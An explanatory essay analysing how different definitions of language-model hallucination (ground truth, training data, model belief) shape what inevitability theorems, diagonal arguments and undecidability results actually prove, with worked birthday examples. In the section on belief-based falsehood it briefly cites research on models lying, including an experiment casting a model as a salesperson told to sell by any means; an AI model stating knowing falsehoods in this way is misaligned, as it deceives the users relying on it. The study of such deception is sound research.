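# How the definition of hallucination determines what inevitability proofs establish

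## Three definitions of a model's falsehood

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate text, a computer draws one token at a time, and each draw depends on the tokens before it. A user supplies an opening text, the prompt, and gets back a continuation. Some authors leave out the probabilities and treat a model as a function that returns one text for each prompt. In both cases, developers fit the model to a large body of text, its training data, which determines how it behaves. The result is a base model. Most models that people talk to have been trained further to behave as assistants.

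Models sometimes write fluent sentences that are false. This is commonly called hallucination, which the Merriam-Webster dictionary defined in 2023 as "a plausible but false or misleading response" from an AI algorithm. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

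Developers have made such mistakes rarer, and several theorists have asked whether anyone could eliminate them. Their answers are inevitability proofs, which start from a definition of hallucination and some assumptions about the model and the world, and conclude that every model of a certain kind must hallucinate. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) assume little more than that the model is computable, meaning that a program can work out its answer to any prompt in finite time, and conclude that every such model errs in some possible world. Kalai and Vempala assume much more, including calibration (roughly, that the model's probabilities match how often things turn out to be true), and derive a minimum error rate for one class of facts.

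A proof that hallucination is inevitable needs some assumption that rules out the easy ways of never being wrong. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, provided that this answer does not count as one. A model that only recites an error-free training text also makes none. This is partly why people who prove such theorems can disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and Vempala, despite their title, warn readers against concluding that it is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the 2025 paper, lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" among common misconceptions and answers "They are not", because models can abstain.

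### What a statement is checked against

In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a user gives a model a passage which says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. Liu and colleagues expect a researcher on summarization to call the reply a hallucination, because it contradicts the passage. A researcher on general question answering might say it is not one, because it is true. The two researchers agree on the facts but differ over the reference standard, which is whatever one checks a statement against to decide whether it is a hallucination. Liu and colleagues call their version of this standard a "reference world model", and they want anyone who reports a hallucination to specify it first.

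Researchers have changed the reference standard for "hallucination" before. According to Liu and colleagues, machine translation researchers first used the word for translations that had nothing to do with the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Later authors extended it to fluent text that is wrong about the world.

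An older distinction separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict a source the user supplied, from extrinsic ones, which go beyond that source and so have to be checked elsewhere. Kalai and Vempala make much the same distinction between "closed-domain" and "open-domain" hallucinations, and their theorem concerns the open-domain kind. They see no clear statistical reason why a model must produce closed-domain hallucinations, because if one can check the output against the source, one can also filter out the mistakes.

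Calling a hallucination extrinsic does not settle the reference standard, though. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the word for statements that are wrong about the real world. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, use it for statements that are inconsistent with the training data. Where there is no supplied source, three definitions are available:

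- Disagreement with a ground-truth function: a statement is a hallucination if it differs from the correct answer, or from every acceptable answer, which this function assigns to the prompt.
- Departure from the training data: a statement is a hallucination if the training data do not support it.
- Contradiction of the model's own beliefs: a statement is a hallucination if the model itself treats it as false.

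Xu and colleagues use the strictest form of the ground-truth definition, in which each prompt has exactly one correct answer. Bang and colleagues argue for judging hallucination against the training data instead. They say that checking a statement against the truth requires an authority outside the model, and people may disagree about who that is, whereas the training data are part of the model's history. They would reserve "factuality" for whether a statement is true.

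The belief-based notion depends on what a model treats as true, which researchers infer from consistent answers, internal signals or the probabilities it assigns. Hardly anyone calls this notion hallucination. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting deception, calls a statement that the model believes to be false a "knowing falsehood", and *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) says that people conflate lying with hallucination, although the two are distinct. The notion belongs in this comparison because the same conflation appears in discussion of the theorems. Kalai and Vempala remark that in a world with perfect training data, their bound on false statements is also a bound on how often a model must "lie", but by lying they mean disagreeing with the training data.

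### One birthday in four cases

Ida Brandt is an invented piano tuner about whom almost nobody has written. Her birthday is 9 October. A user asks a model for the date, and the model gives one without hedging. The table shows how each definition classifies the answer in four situations.

| Case | The model states | Hallucination by ground truth? | Hallucination by training data? | Hallucination by model belief? |
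|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The data contain no date for her, and the model guesses | 9 October (true) | No | Yes | No |
| 2. The data contain a misprint, 9 November, and the model believes it | 9 November (false) | Yes | No | No |
| 3. The data have 9 October, and the model believes it | 2 May (false) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The data have 9 November, and the model believes it | 9 October (true) | No | Yes | Yes |

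Case 1 is a lucky guess. The training-data column has a "yes" because nothing in the data supports the date, though nothing contradicts it either. Bang and colleagues treat a similar example the same way. When a model describes the collections of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, they count the description as a hallucination because the store is absent from the training data.

The entry in the last column of case 1 is less certain, because it depends on the assumption that a guessing model has no belief about the date. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gives each less than a 0.3 per cent chance, so one could say that it treats whichever date it names as almost certainly false. The entry would then be "yes".

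In case 2 the user gets a wrong date, but under two of the definitions this is not a hallucination. Bang and colleagues explicitly exclude content that any part of the training data supports. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo, which is out of date but not a hallucination by their definition. Yona and colleagues call errors in which the model is fully confident "honest mistakes".

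Case 3 is the only one in which something has gone wrong under all three definitions. The experiments in *Can LLMs Lie?* aim to create situations like it, for instance by casting the model as a salesperson who must sell a product by any means. Case 4 could arise the same way if someone tells the model to give a false birthday and the date it picks happens to be right. Anyone who takes the data or the model's beliefs as the standard has to accept that a true statement can be a hallucination, although that sounds odd.

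Two cases in the table are hallucinations by ground truth and two are hallucinations by belief, but only case 3 is a hallucination by both. The data and belief columns differ only in case 1, because in this example the model has learned whatever the data contain. Training does not always achieve this. If the data had the right date but the model had learned a wrong one, it would contradict the data when it stated what it believed.

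Whether a study checks claims for truth or for support in a source can change its result. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of one model further on Wikipedia articles, one with ordinary training and one with differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can influence the model. Graduate students then judged claims from the generated articles both for truth and for support in the original Wikipedia article. Among articles that an automatic checker had scored low, the truth score hardly differed between the versions (0.18 and 0.17), but the support score fell from 0.19 with ordinary training to 0.09 with differentially private training. The sample was small, with thirty articles in all.

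Some authors keep truth as the standard and add a condition about how confidently an error is stated. Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as an error stated without appropriate qualification, so "possibly 9 November" in case 2 would not be one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) similarly write of "confident, plausible falsehoods" in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

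### Trivial, worst-case and practically relevant claims

Two proofs can share a reference standard and still differ greatly in what they establish. Kalai and Vempala mention, before they get to their own theorem, that a model which gives every string a positive probability will hallucinate with positive probability. The whole argument fits in a line. Write *D*(*x*) for the probability of text *x* and *H* for the set of texts that count as hallucinations. The hallucination rate is then

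$$D(H)=\sum_{x\in H}D(x),$$

and if every *D*(*x*) is above zero and *H* contains at least one text, the sum is above zero.

This claim is trivial, in that it follows directly from a definition or an assumption and gives no information specific to language models. The same argument proves that the model will sometimes print the correct date of Ida Brandt's birthday, or any given page of a telephone directory. It works for any reference standard that at least one possible text violates. It also gives no useful lower bound on the hallucination rate. If *D*(*H*) were 10⁻³⁰, a service that gave a trillion answers a day would take about 10¹⁸ days, on average, to produce one hallucination. Kalai and Vempala rightly conclude that the rate is what matters.

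A practically relevant claim bounds how often a model errs on prompts it is likely to receive. The theorem that Kalai and Vempala prove may qualify, as may the extension that Kalai and colleagues published in 2026. They say that if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. Researchers can compare such a figure with a model's actual error rate. Whether it matters to users depends on how well the assumptions fit the models they use, and on what they ask. A model could be wrong about most piano tuners and seldom mislead anyone if nearly all the questions were about film stars.

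The worst-case claim lies between these. It states that the model fails on at least one truth or prompt, but not how often such cases arise. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) defines hallucination narrowly, as an incorrect definite answer to a yes-or-no question, and notes that a computable system which must answer every question in a sufficiently expressive formal domain will get some of them wrong. This follows directly from the undecidability results of Church and Turing in the 1930s and holds for any computable system, neural or rule-based. Imamura explicitly adds that worst-case theorems of this type do not estimate how often deployed models hallucinate. Conversely, an algorithm exists that answers every question correctly in some simple theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone, but its existence is no evidence that a deployed language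 model will do the same.

### The order of "for every" and "there is"

Worst-case claims are easy to misread, because their strength depends on word order. For every person there is a day that is their birthday. It does not follow that there is a day that is every person's birthday. Now compare two claims about models:

- For every model there is a question that it answers wrongly.
- There is a question that every model answers wrongly.

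If there is a question that every model gets wrong, then every model gets some question wrong, but the converse is false. Suppose there are only two models, one wrong only about Ida Brandt's birthday and the other wrong only about her brother's. Each model gets a question wrong, but no question is answered wrongly by both, so a user who knew which model to ask about each person would never get a wrong date.

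In the theorems of Xu and colleagues, the ground truth varies as well as the question. Their most general result is that for every computable model *h*, there is a computable ground-truth function *f* on which *h* hallucinates. They note that *f* differs from one model to another, since a diagonal argument constructs it to disagree with the given model. No single computable *f* makes every computable model hallucinate, because some program computes *f*. That program is itself a computable function from prompts to answers, which is nearly all that Xu and colleagues require of a model, and it is never wrong about *f*.

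They also prove that a single function can make many models give wrong answers. The models must form a collection that a program can list. This condition is weak, because all models that run in polynomial time, and so all current ones by their account, belong to such a collection. But this proof also fixes the models first and then constructs the truth from their answers. Ida Brandt's birthday does not depend on any model's answer, so neither theorem implies that a model will get it wrong.

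## Disagreement with a ground-truth function

Xu and colleagues can build a truth out of a model's own answers because their definitions put almost no restriction on what counts as a truth. They start from the set *S* of all finite strings of tokens, which a program can list in some order as $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on. A ground-truth function *f* gives each string *s* exactly one correct completion, *f*(*s*). The function must be computable, and the set of all its pairs of prompt and answer is the formal world of *f*:

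$$\mathcal{G}_f=\{(s,f(s)) : s\in S\}.$$

Every computable function defines a formal world in which its outputs are the correct answers. The correct answer to "Is 9 prime?" is therefore "no" in some of these worlds and "yes" in others.

A model *h*, in this framework, comes with its whole training history. Write $h^{[0]}$ for the model before training and $h^{[j]}$ for the model after it has processed the first *j* examples, from $(s_0,f(s_0))$ to $(s_{j-1},f(s_{j-1}))$. Each of these states must return an answer to any prompt in finite time, and a computer must be able to carry out the training. Otherwise developers may use any architecture, any number of examples and as much time as they like. The model *h* hallucinates with respect to *f* if every state gets some prompt wrong:

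$$\forall j\ \exists s:\ h^{[j]}(s)\neq f(s).$$

A model that makes mistakes early in training can still be free of hallucination under this definition, provided that some later state agrees with *f* on every prompt. One wrong answer among infinitely many prompts disqualifies a state, and so does a right answer in different words, because only the exact string *f*(*s*) counts as correct for a prompt *s*.

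Xu and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination in this sense is "no longer related to correctness or factualness in the real world". They work in a formal world because, they note, formally defining meaning for the real world is still an open problem.

### The diagonal argument

Georg Cantor used the diagonal argument in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Xu and colleagues apply it to a list of models. The table shows a small version with three models and three yes-or-no prompts.

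| | Is 7 prime? | Is 8 prime? | Is 9 prime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | yes |
| Model C | no | yes | **no** |
| Ground truth *f* | no | no | yes |

The bold answers on the diagonal are A's about 7, B's about 8 and C's about 9. Reversing each one gives the bottom row, *f*, so A disagrees with *f* about 7, B about 8 and C about 9, whatever the rest of the table contains. The same method works for a list of any length, as long as there is a prompt for each model.

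Model A is right about all three numbers under ordinary arithmetic. It hallucinates with respect to *f* only because *f* labels 7 composite and 9 prime.

The proof also requires infinitely many prompts if the list of models is infinite. Three yes-or-no prompts have only eight possible rows of answers, so a list of eight models could contain every row, and one of those models would be right whatever the correct answers were.

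The full proof (Theorem 1) also has to deal with training, since each model on the list $h_0, h_1, \ldots$ has infinitely many states. Xu and colleagues merge them all into a single list by putting the state $h_i^{[j]}$ in position

$$k=\frac{(i+j)(i+j+1)}{2}+j,$$

which gives the order $h_0^{[0]}, h_1^{[0]}, h_0^{[1]}, h_2^{[0]}$ and so on. Write $\hat h_k$ for the state in position *k*. They then define

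$$f(s_k)=\Delta(\hat h_k(s_k)),$$

where Δ is any computable rule that returns a different string from the one it receives, such as the next string in the list. So $\hat h_k$ is wrong about $s_k$, for every *k*.

The models learn from examples of *f*, and *f* depends on what the models answer, but each value of *f* depends only on earlier values, so this is not circular. Because *k* is never smaller than *j*, the state in position *k* has seen at most the first *k* examples, all of which come before $s_k$. A program can therefore compute $f(s_0)$, use it wherever it is needed in training, then compute $f(s_1)$, and so on. This makes *f* computable, as the definition requires.

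The construction needs a program that can list the models, but no program can list every computable function that always gives an answer. If $h_0, h_1, \ldots$ were such a list, with prompts and answers encoded as numbers, the function $g(i)=h_i(i)+1$ would also be computable and always give an answer, yet it would differ from every function on the list. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem in Theorem 1 by including only models that some fixed program can prove will always finish.

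### Infinitely many errors, and a single model

Because one wrong answer per model might seem negligible, Xu and colleagues prove a stronger result in Theorem 2. They choose $f(s_i)$ to differ from the answers of all the states $\hat h_0$ to $\hat h_i$. Then $\hat h_0$ is wrong about every prompt, and $\hat h_k$ is wrong about every prompt from $s_k$ onwards. With this $f$, each model on the list is wrong about all but finitely many prompts, far more often than users of language models experience.

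The step fails for yes-or-no questions because, if one model answers "yes" and another "no", *f* cannot differ from both. A small change repairs this by having each prompt defeat just one model, in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, and so on. Each model comes up infinitely often, so each is wrong infinitely often, but the argument no longer shows that it is wrong on all but finitely many prompts.

Theorem 3 covers any single computable model, including one that nobody can prove always to finish. The list now contains only the states of that one model, and the same construction produces a truth on which each state errs infinitely often. With $\exists^{\infty}$ for "there are infinitely many", the theorem reads

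$$\forall h\ \exists f\ \forall j\ \exists^{\infty} s:\ h^{[j]}(s)\neq f(s).$$

In words, for every training procedure there is a truth that defeats it, however long the training lasts.

Theorem 4 gives a more concrete example, in which a model has to learn an ordering of strings, such as a ranking of films. At stage *n*, it has seen how the first 2*n* strings compare with one another. It then has to answer whether $s_{2n+1}$ comes before $s_{2n}$, although its examples mention neither. Xu and colleagues order these two strings the opposite way to the model's answer, and put both after all the earlier ones to keep the ordering consistent. They repeat this at every stage, so the model always gets the new question wrong.

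Xu and colleagues also derive from Theorem 3 the corollary that no computable model can prevent itself from hallucinating. A model that could do so would agree with every *f*, which the theorem rules out. They conclude that prompting a model to reason step by step or to verify its answers cannot eliminate hallucination. They apply the same reasoning to a group of models that vote on an answer, since the group is itself a computable function from prompts to answers.

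This is correct, but the ground-truth function that the improved model gets wrong may differ from the one the original got wrong. With a self-check, Model C might well answer all three questions about primes correctly. The corollary guarantees only that one could then construct a new *f* that the checked model gets wrong.

### Every computable truth has a perfect model

Xu and colleagues' guiding question is whether developers can, for any ground-truth function *f*, train a model that agrees with *f* on every prompt. Read literally, the question allows developers to choose the training procedure after they know *f*. The answer is then yes, because the procedure can ignore the examples and return a program that computes *f*. Xu and colleagues answer no because they require a single procedure to work for every *f*.

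Building the perfect model does not require already knowing the truth. Xu and colleagues prove in an appendix that, for any collection of computable truths that a program can list, one training procedure can learn each of them without error from finitely many examples. They adapt this result from earlier work in learning theory. E. Mark Gold published the classic treatment in 1967.

A simple procedure is to go through the list after each example and pick the first function that fits all the examples so far. Only finitely many wrong functions come before the right one, and each is ruled out when a prompt appears on which it differs from the right one. The procedure therefore eventually picks the right function and keeps it, although the developers cannot tell when this has happened.

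The functions that a program can compute in polynomial time form such a collection, so a single procedure could in principle learn any one of them perfectly, but it must fail on some truth outside the collection. Theorem 3 therefore does not show that any particular computable truth is impossible to learn, whatever the size of the collection.

Later writers sometimes leave out the choice of ground-truth function. According to the survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the diagonal argument proves that however large or well trained a model is, "there will always exist specific queries on which it hallucinates". That would follow if the ground-truth function were the same for all models, but in the argument it varies with the model.

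*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that there is a single ground truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. The proof puts all computable models in a list and makes the true answer to the *i*-th prompt differ from the answers of the first *i* models. No program can produce this list, so the resulting ground truth is not computable.

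Suzuki and colleagues also remark that learning becomes possible if the ground truth is known to be computable. This does not contradict Theorem 3, but it holds only for a trainer that can go through all computable functions, which no program can do.

### Undecidable questions

These proofs construct a ground-truth function for a specific list of models. Other proofs start from an existing mathematical question, most often the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case.

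Suppose that a model could correctly determine whether any given program stops. Someone could then write a program that queries the model about whether the program itself stops, and then does the opposite of what the model predicts. If the output is "it stops", the program runs forever, and if the output is "it runs forever", the program stops, so the model is wrong about this program in both cases.

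The errors must also be infinite in number, because adding a list of corrections to a model with finitely many errors would produce a computable model with none. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) contains a theorem that any standard model makes infinitely many errors.

Here the ground-truth function gives whether each program eventually stops, and every computable model gets at least one program wrong. The function is the same for all models, not constructed to contradict a particular one. The proof assumes that users may ask about any program and that the model must always answer either "it stops" or "it runs forever". No single program makes every model wrong, because a model that always gives the same answer will be right about that program if the answer happens to be the correct one.

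The ground-truth function in such a proof has to be uncomputable. Xu and colleagues mention this case in one sentence but do not pursue it, because a computable model obviously cannot reproduce an uncomputable function.

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, try to get much more out of undecidability. They make five assertions, covering everything from the training data to fact-checking, and conclude that hallucination is unavoidable at every stage. The argument about text generation runs as follows:

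1. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can simulate any Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any algorithm.
2. So no program can tell, for every such model and prompt, whether the model will ever stop generating text.
3. So a model cannot know in advance how long its output will be, or what it will contain.
4. So it can generate anything, including false statements.

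The second step depends on models that may run forever. Developers usually prevent this by capping output length, and Xu and colleagues assume in their definition that models always finish.

The last step of the argument by Banerjee and colleagues is the weakest. A calculator cannot produce the product of 382 and 749 before doing the multiplication, but that does not make the product wrong. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) treats their argument as mainly about detecting hallucinations, and undecidability is more relevant to detection than to whether the statements are true.

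In their argument about fact-checking, Banerjee and colleagues define a hallucination as any output that differs by even one character from the output of an ideal model, *B*. This is essentially the definition of Xu and colleagues with *B* in place of *f*. But Banerjee and colleagues also assume that *B* is a Turing machine that responds to every prompt, so by their own definition at least one machine, *B* itself, never hallucinates. Their proof that no fact-checker can correct every output has the same problem, because the checker receives *B* as an input and could run it and return the result.

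They first assert that no training data can contain every true fact. To prove this, they imagine a model stating that some true facts are outside its training data. If the statement is false, the model has hallucinated. If it is true, they still count it as a hallucination because the training data cannot verify it. The reference standard therefore changes from the truth to the training data between the two cases. A model that never makes the statement avoids both.

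*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, argues that hallucinations are inevitable because there are statements that mathematicians can neither prove nor refute. But Suzuki and colleagues point out that a model can answer correctly about one such statement, the continuum hypothesis (a claim about the sizes of infinite sets), by saying that the standard axioms neither prove nor disprove it. Turing's result concerns a whole family of questions, each of which has a definite answer, so it does not imply that any particular question has no correct answer.

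### Computable but slow tasks

Xu and colleagues also consider ordinary tasks whose answers can be computed, but not quickly. They assume that a model provably finishes in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the prompt's length. Such a model must get some cases wrong on any task that cannot be done in polynomial time.

| Task | Correct answer | Why polynomial time is too little |
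|---|---|---|
| Listing strings | All strings of length *m* made of two characters | The answer contains 2ᵐ strings |
| Presburger arithmetic | Whether a statement about addition is provable | Deciding takes doubly exponential time |
| Subset sum | Whether some of *m* given integers add up to *q* | Follows if P ≠ NP |
| Boolean satisfiability | Whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true | Follows if P ≠ NP |

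P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. The entries for listing and Presburger arithmetic do not depend on this conjecture. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is an example Imamura gives of a decidable theory, but any algorithm that decides it takes far more steps on long statements than a polynomial-time model can take.

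This version of the argument is closest to practice, since the truth is ordinary mathematics and actual models have the time limit it assumes. Still, it does not establish how long a list must be before a model starts to fail, because a program could store the answers for all lists up to any chosen length and stay within that limit.

Xu and colleagues asked three models from 2023 to list all strings of a given length made of the letters a and b. They gave each model three attempts and counted one correct list as a success. Llama 2 managed strings of up to two letters, GPT-3.5 up to five and GPT-4 up to six. Xu and colleagues regard this as confirming their prediction, although they were surprised that the models failed when the answers were so short.

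The complete list for seven letters has 128 strings, or 896 characters, far less than these models could write, so the time limit cannot explain the failure. Xu and colleagues also gave five models examples of picking out the fifth character of a string, a task that their theory classes as learnable. All five failed when the strings were 256 characters long. These mistakes fall well within the limits that the theorems set, and the theorems do not explain them.

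### From the formal world to the real one

Xu and colleagues extend their theorems to actual language models in a single step. They argue that the formal world is part of the real world, so if hallucination is inevitable in the formal world, it is also inevitable in the real one.

Arguments of this form are often sound, but they require that questions about the part keep their answers when they are treated as questions about the whole. Anyone who gets a question about Norway wrong also gets a question about Europe wrong, because the correct answer is the same in both cases. The formal world in the table of primes doesn't meet this requirement, because it pairs "Is 9 prime?" with "yes", and that pair is not part of the real world. Formal worlds contradict one another, so they cannot all be part of the real world, and the proof does not show that the one it constructs is part of it.

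In a footnote, Xu and colleagues allow "real world" to mean a world that someone constructs for a particular scenario. For instance, a warehouse might number its shelves by its own rule and train a model on examples. On this reading, *f* is any rule that a user might have in mind, and the theorem means that no training procedure can learn every computable rule from examples. This fits the current version of their abstract, where they write that models inevitably hallucinate "if used as general problem solvers". The theorem does limit generality, but the rule that the proof constructs to defeat a given model depends on that model's own answers, and a warehouse would have no reason to use such a rule.

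Turing's trick, used instead of Theorem 3, also gives a weaker conclusion about the world as it is. If a model always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same prompt, someone can write a program that asks the model "What does this program print?", with the program's own code included in the question, and then prints something other than the model's answer. The program finishes because the model does, so the question has a definite answer, and the model gets it wrong.

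So every such model answers at least one real question incorrectly. But the program has to contain or call a complete copy of the model, so a user who never asks the model about programs that run it will never encounter this error.

Actual models also accept prompts only up to some maximum length. There are finitely many such prompts, so a table with the right answer to each would count as a computable model without errors. With 100,000 different tokens and prompts of 100 tokens, the table would need 10⁵⁰⁰ entries, so nobody will ever build it. The obstacles are the table's size and people's ignorance of the answers, not limits of computability. The infinitely many errors in Theorems 2 and 3 may all concern prompts too long for the model to read. Even where they do not, their total probability can be tiny, as Suzuki and colleagues stress.

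Xu and colleagues say Theorem 3 does not apply to models that can consult a database, search engine or other tool, because these models get information about *f* from outside their training examples. They consider such tools a potentially effective remedy but leave open whether they work at scale.

The exemption cannot cover every outside tool. A calculator or a code interpreter is a program, so a model that uses one is still a computable function, and the diagonal argument applies to the two together just as it applies to a group of models. An outside source qualifies for the exemption only if it supplies facts about *f* that the combined system could not have computed. A register of births does this for Ida Brandt's birthday, because a person wrote the date down.

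Xu and colleagues do not estimate how often a model will err. They list the risk of hallucination on real problems as an open question that probabilistic methods could help answer, and they also leave open which real problems a model could provably solve without hallucinating. They think hallucination cannot be eliminated, but they expect that developers can reduce its severity for many applications.

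Nevertheless, they derive practical advice from the theorems, including that no language model should make safety-critical decisions without human control. Theorem 3 doesn't support this advice, though there may be good reasons for it. The theorem requires only that *h* be computable, so it applies equally to the software in an autopilot or a pacemaker, which also disagrees infinitely often with some function *f*.

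## Acceptable answers, abstention and error rates

Xu and colleagues judge answers against the truth very strictly. Each prompt has one correct string, "I don't know" is wrong unless it happens to be that string, and a model counts as hallucinating if even one of its infinitely many answers is wrong. We can relax any of these conditions and still check answers against the truth. Allowing several correct answers hardly affects the theorem. Allowing abstention makes it false as stated, and asking how often errors occur, instead of whether any occur, removes most of its practical significance.

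### Sets of acceptable answers

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, a critic of the diagonal theorems, objects to the single correct string because many sentences can share a meaning. Suzuki and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the single string with a set. Their ground truth *F* assigns to each prompt *s* a set *F*(*s*) of acceptable answers, and a model *h* hallucinates on *s* if

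$$h(s)\notin F(s).$$

The definition requires every set of acceptable answers to have at least one member, since otherwise any answer would be a hallucination. Even questions that mathematicians cannot settle can have acceptable answers. For example, it is acceptable to say that the standard axioms leave the continuum hypothesis open. This reply is an answer rather than an abstention because it makes a definite claim about the axioms, and the same claim would be false of a statement that has a proof.

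The rule also resolves a paradox in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*. The paper claims that no model can correctly answer a prompt asking for a grammatical sentence that the model is incapable of generating. A model that gives every string a positive probability can generate every sentence, so no sentence fits the request. Either the set of acceptable answers is empty, or it contains a reply such as "There is no such sentence", which the model can give.

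The diagonal argument still works when each prompt has a set of acceptable answers. In slides about their work, Suzuki and colleagues redraw the diagonal table with sets in the bottom row. For each prompt, the proof needs only a non-empty set that excludes the answers of the models listed so far. The set can have one member or very many. For the thousandth prompt, it could contain every string except the answers of the first thousand models, and all thousand would still be wrong.

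Allowing a prompt to have a set of acceptable answers does not by itself block the proof. The theorem asserts only that there is some ground truth on which the model hallucinates, and that ground truth can still have one correct answer per prompt. Blocking the proof requires restricting the sets. Requiring a set that contains an answer to also contain all its paraphrases is not enough, because the ground truth can then be chosen to exclude whole meanings instead of strings, and there are infinitely many meanings. But if every set must contain "I don't know", the proof fails, because a model that always gives that answer is never wrong.

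### Whether "I don't know" is an error

Xu and colleagues are inconsistent about abstention. A model that replies "I don't know" to "Is 9 prime?" hallucinates under their formal definition, because *f* returns a different answer. But they write in their discussion that a model that never answers "will never hallucinate".

One of their experiments also departs from the definition. They wrote binary numbers with the letters a and b, used a dollar sign for "less than", gave five models a list of examples, and asked whether further statements were true. A model could pass by answering "unknown" to every statement that involved a string missing from the examples. The formal definition would count those answers as errors, because the ground truth for this task is always "yes" or "no". No model passed in any case. The models tended to be inconsistent, for example answering "unknown" to one statement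 and "true" to its reverse.

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* adopts the strict definition. It argues that a model has to "guess or refuse" on the halting problem, and it counts both as hallucination.

If abstention is never an error, Theorem 3 is false, because a model that always abstains makes no errors in any formal world. Xu and colleagues suggest instead the weaker claim that a model hallucinates in some formal world if it answers even one question that its training data do not cover, however many others it declines.

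This is correct but close to trivial, because whatever the model answers, one can define *f* to give a different answer to that question. The conclusion about infinitely many errors also needs an extra condition, because a model that answers a thousand questions and declines the rest can make at most a thousand errors.

Bowen Xu argues that a model could avoid many supposedly inevitable errors with replies such as "I am not able to solve that", but he does not think that abstention solves the problem. A model that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to work out 1 × 2, even if no record contains the answer. If it answered only from memory, it would have to decline. So once abstention is allowed, the interesting question is how much a model can answer without ever being wrong.

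### Provable and refutable sentences

Imamura considers systems that respond to yes-or-no questions with "yes", "no" or "abstain". Abstaining never counts as a hallucination. A system is sound if it never hallucinates, and it covers a set of questions if it gives a definite answer to each one. A system that always abstains is therefore sound but covers no questions.

A consistent mathematical theory *T* that contains enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, proves some sentences, refutes others (that is, proves their negations), and leaves the rest undecided. Imamura shows that no computable system that always replies can say "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may reply as it likes to the undecided ones.

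The general theorem concerns two sets, *A* and *B*, with no members in common. A third set separates them if it contains all of *A* and none of *B*. If a system answers "yes" to every question in *A* and "no" to every question in *B*, the questions it answers with "yes" form a separating set. For some pairs, no program can decide membership in any separating set, so no computable system can answer every question in both sets correctly. Imamura presents this as an immediate consequence of known results, and relies on earlier work in logic for the fact that the provable and refutable sentences form such a pair.

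To see why they do, let *P* be any program that always replies "yes", "no" or "abstain". Using Gödel's technique, we can write a self-referential sentence *G* in the language of *T* that amounts to "*P* does not reply 'yes' to *G*".

- If *P* replies "yes", then *T* can prove that it does, because running *P* is a finite calculation. So *T* refutes *G*, and *P* should have replied "no".
- If *P* replies "no" or abstains, then *T* can prove that *P* does not reply "yes". That is what *G* states, so *G* is provable and *P* should have replied "yes".

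In both cases *P* fails on a sentence that *T* settles. Abstaining doesn't help, because *G* then has a proof.

To get round this, a program could search through all possible proofs until it finds one that proves the sentence or its negation. It would answer correctly for every sentence that *T* settles, but on an undecided sentence the search would never end, so the program would never abstain. Imamura shows that even programs that are allowed to run forever fail on some harder pairs of sets.

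A program can also limit its search and abstain when it reaches the limit. It then makes no errors and answers every sentence with a short enough proof or refutation. A higher limit gives more coverage, but the program will always abstain on infinitely many provable or refutable sentences. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could add their answers by hand, and the program would then decide which sentences can be proved or refuted, which no program can do.

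For every undecided sentence, such as the continuum hypothesis, it is acceptable to reply that *T* neither proves nor refutes it. But no program can sort all sentences correctly into provable, refutable and undecided, because such a program would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones.

Here the truth is ordinary mathematics and does not depend on the model, unlike in Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues. But the sentence that defeats a particular program does depend on that program, and the theorem does not limit how many other questions the program can answer. A system with access to a register of births could answer every question about a registered person's birthday and abstain on the others, without having to consider a sentence like *G*.

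### How often a model errs

A model that is wrong on infinitely many prompts may still be wrong very rarely. Suzuki and colleagues define the hallucination probability of a model *h* as

$$\mathrm{HP}_\mu(h)=\Pr\big(h(S)\notin F(S)\big),$$

where *S* is a random prompt and the distribution μ gives the probability of each prompt.

Suppose that a prompt has length *L* with probability $2^{-L}$, for *L* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Half of all prompts are then one character long, a quarter are two characters long, and so forth. A model answers every prompt of up to 20 characters correctly and every longer one wrongly. Its error rate is

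$$\sum_{L=21}^{\infty}2^{-L}=2^{-20}=\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

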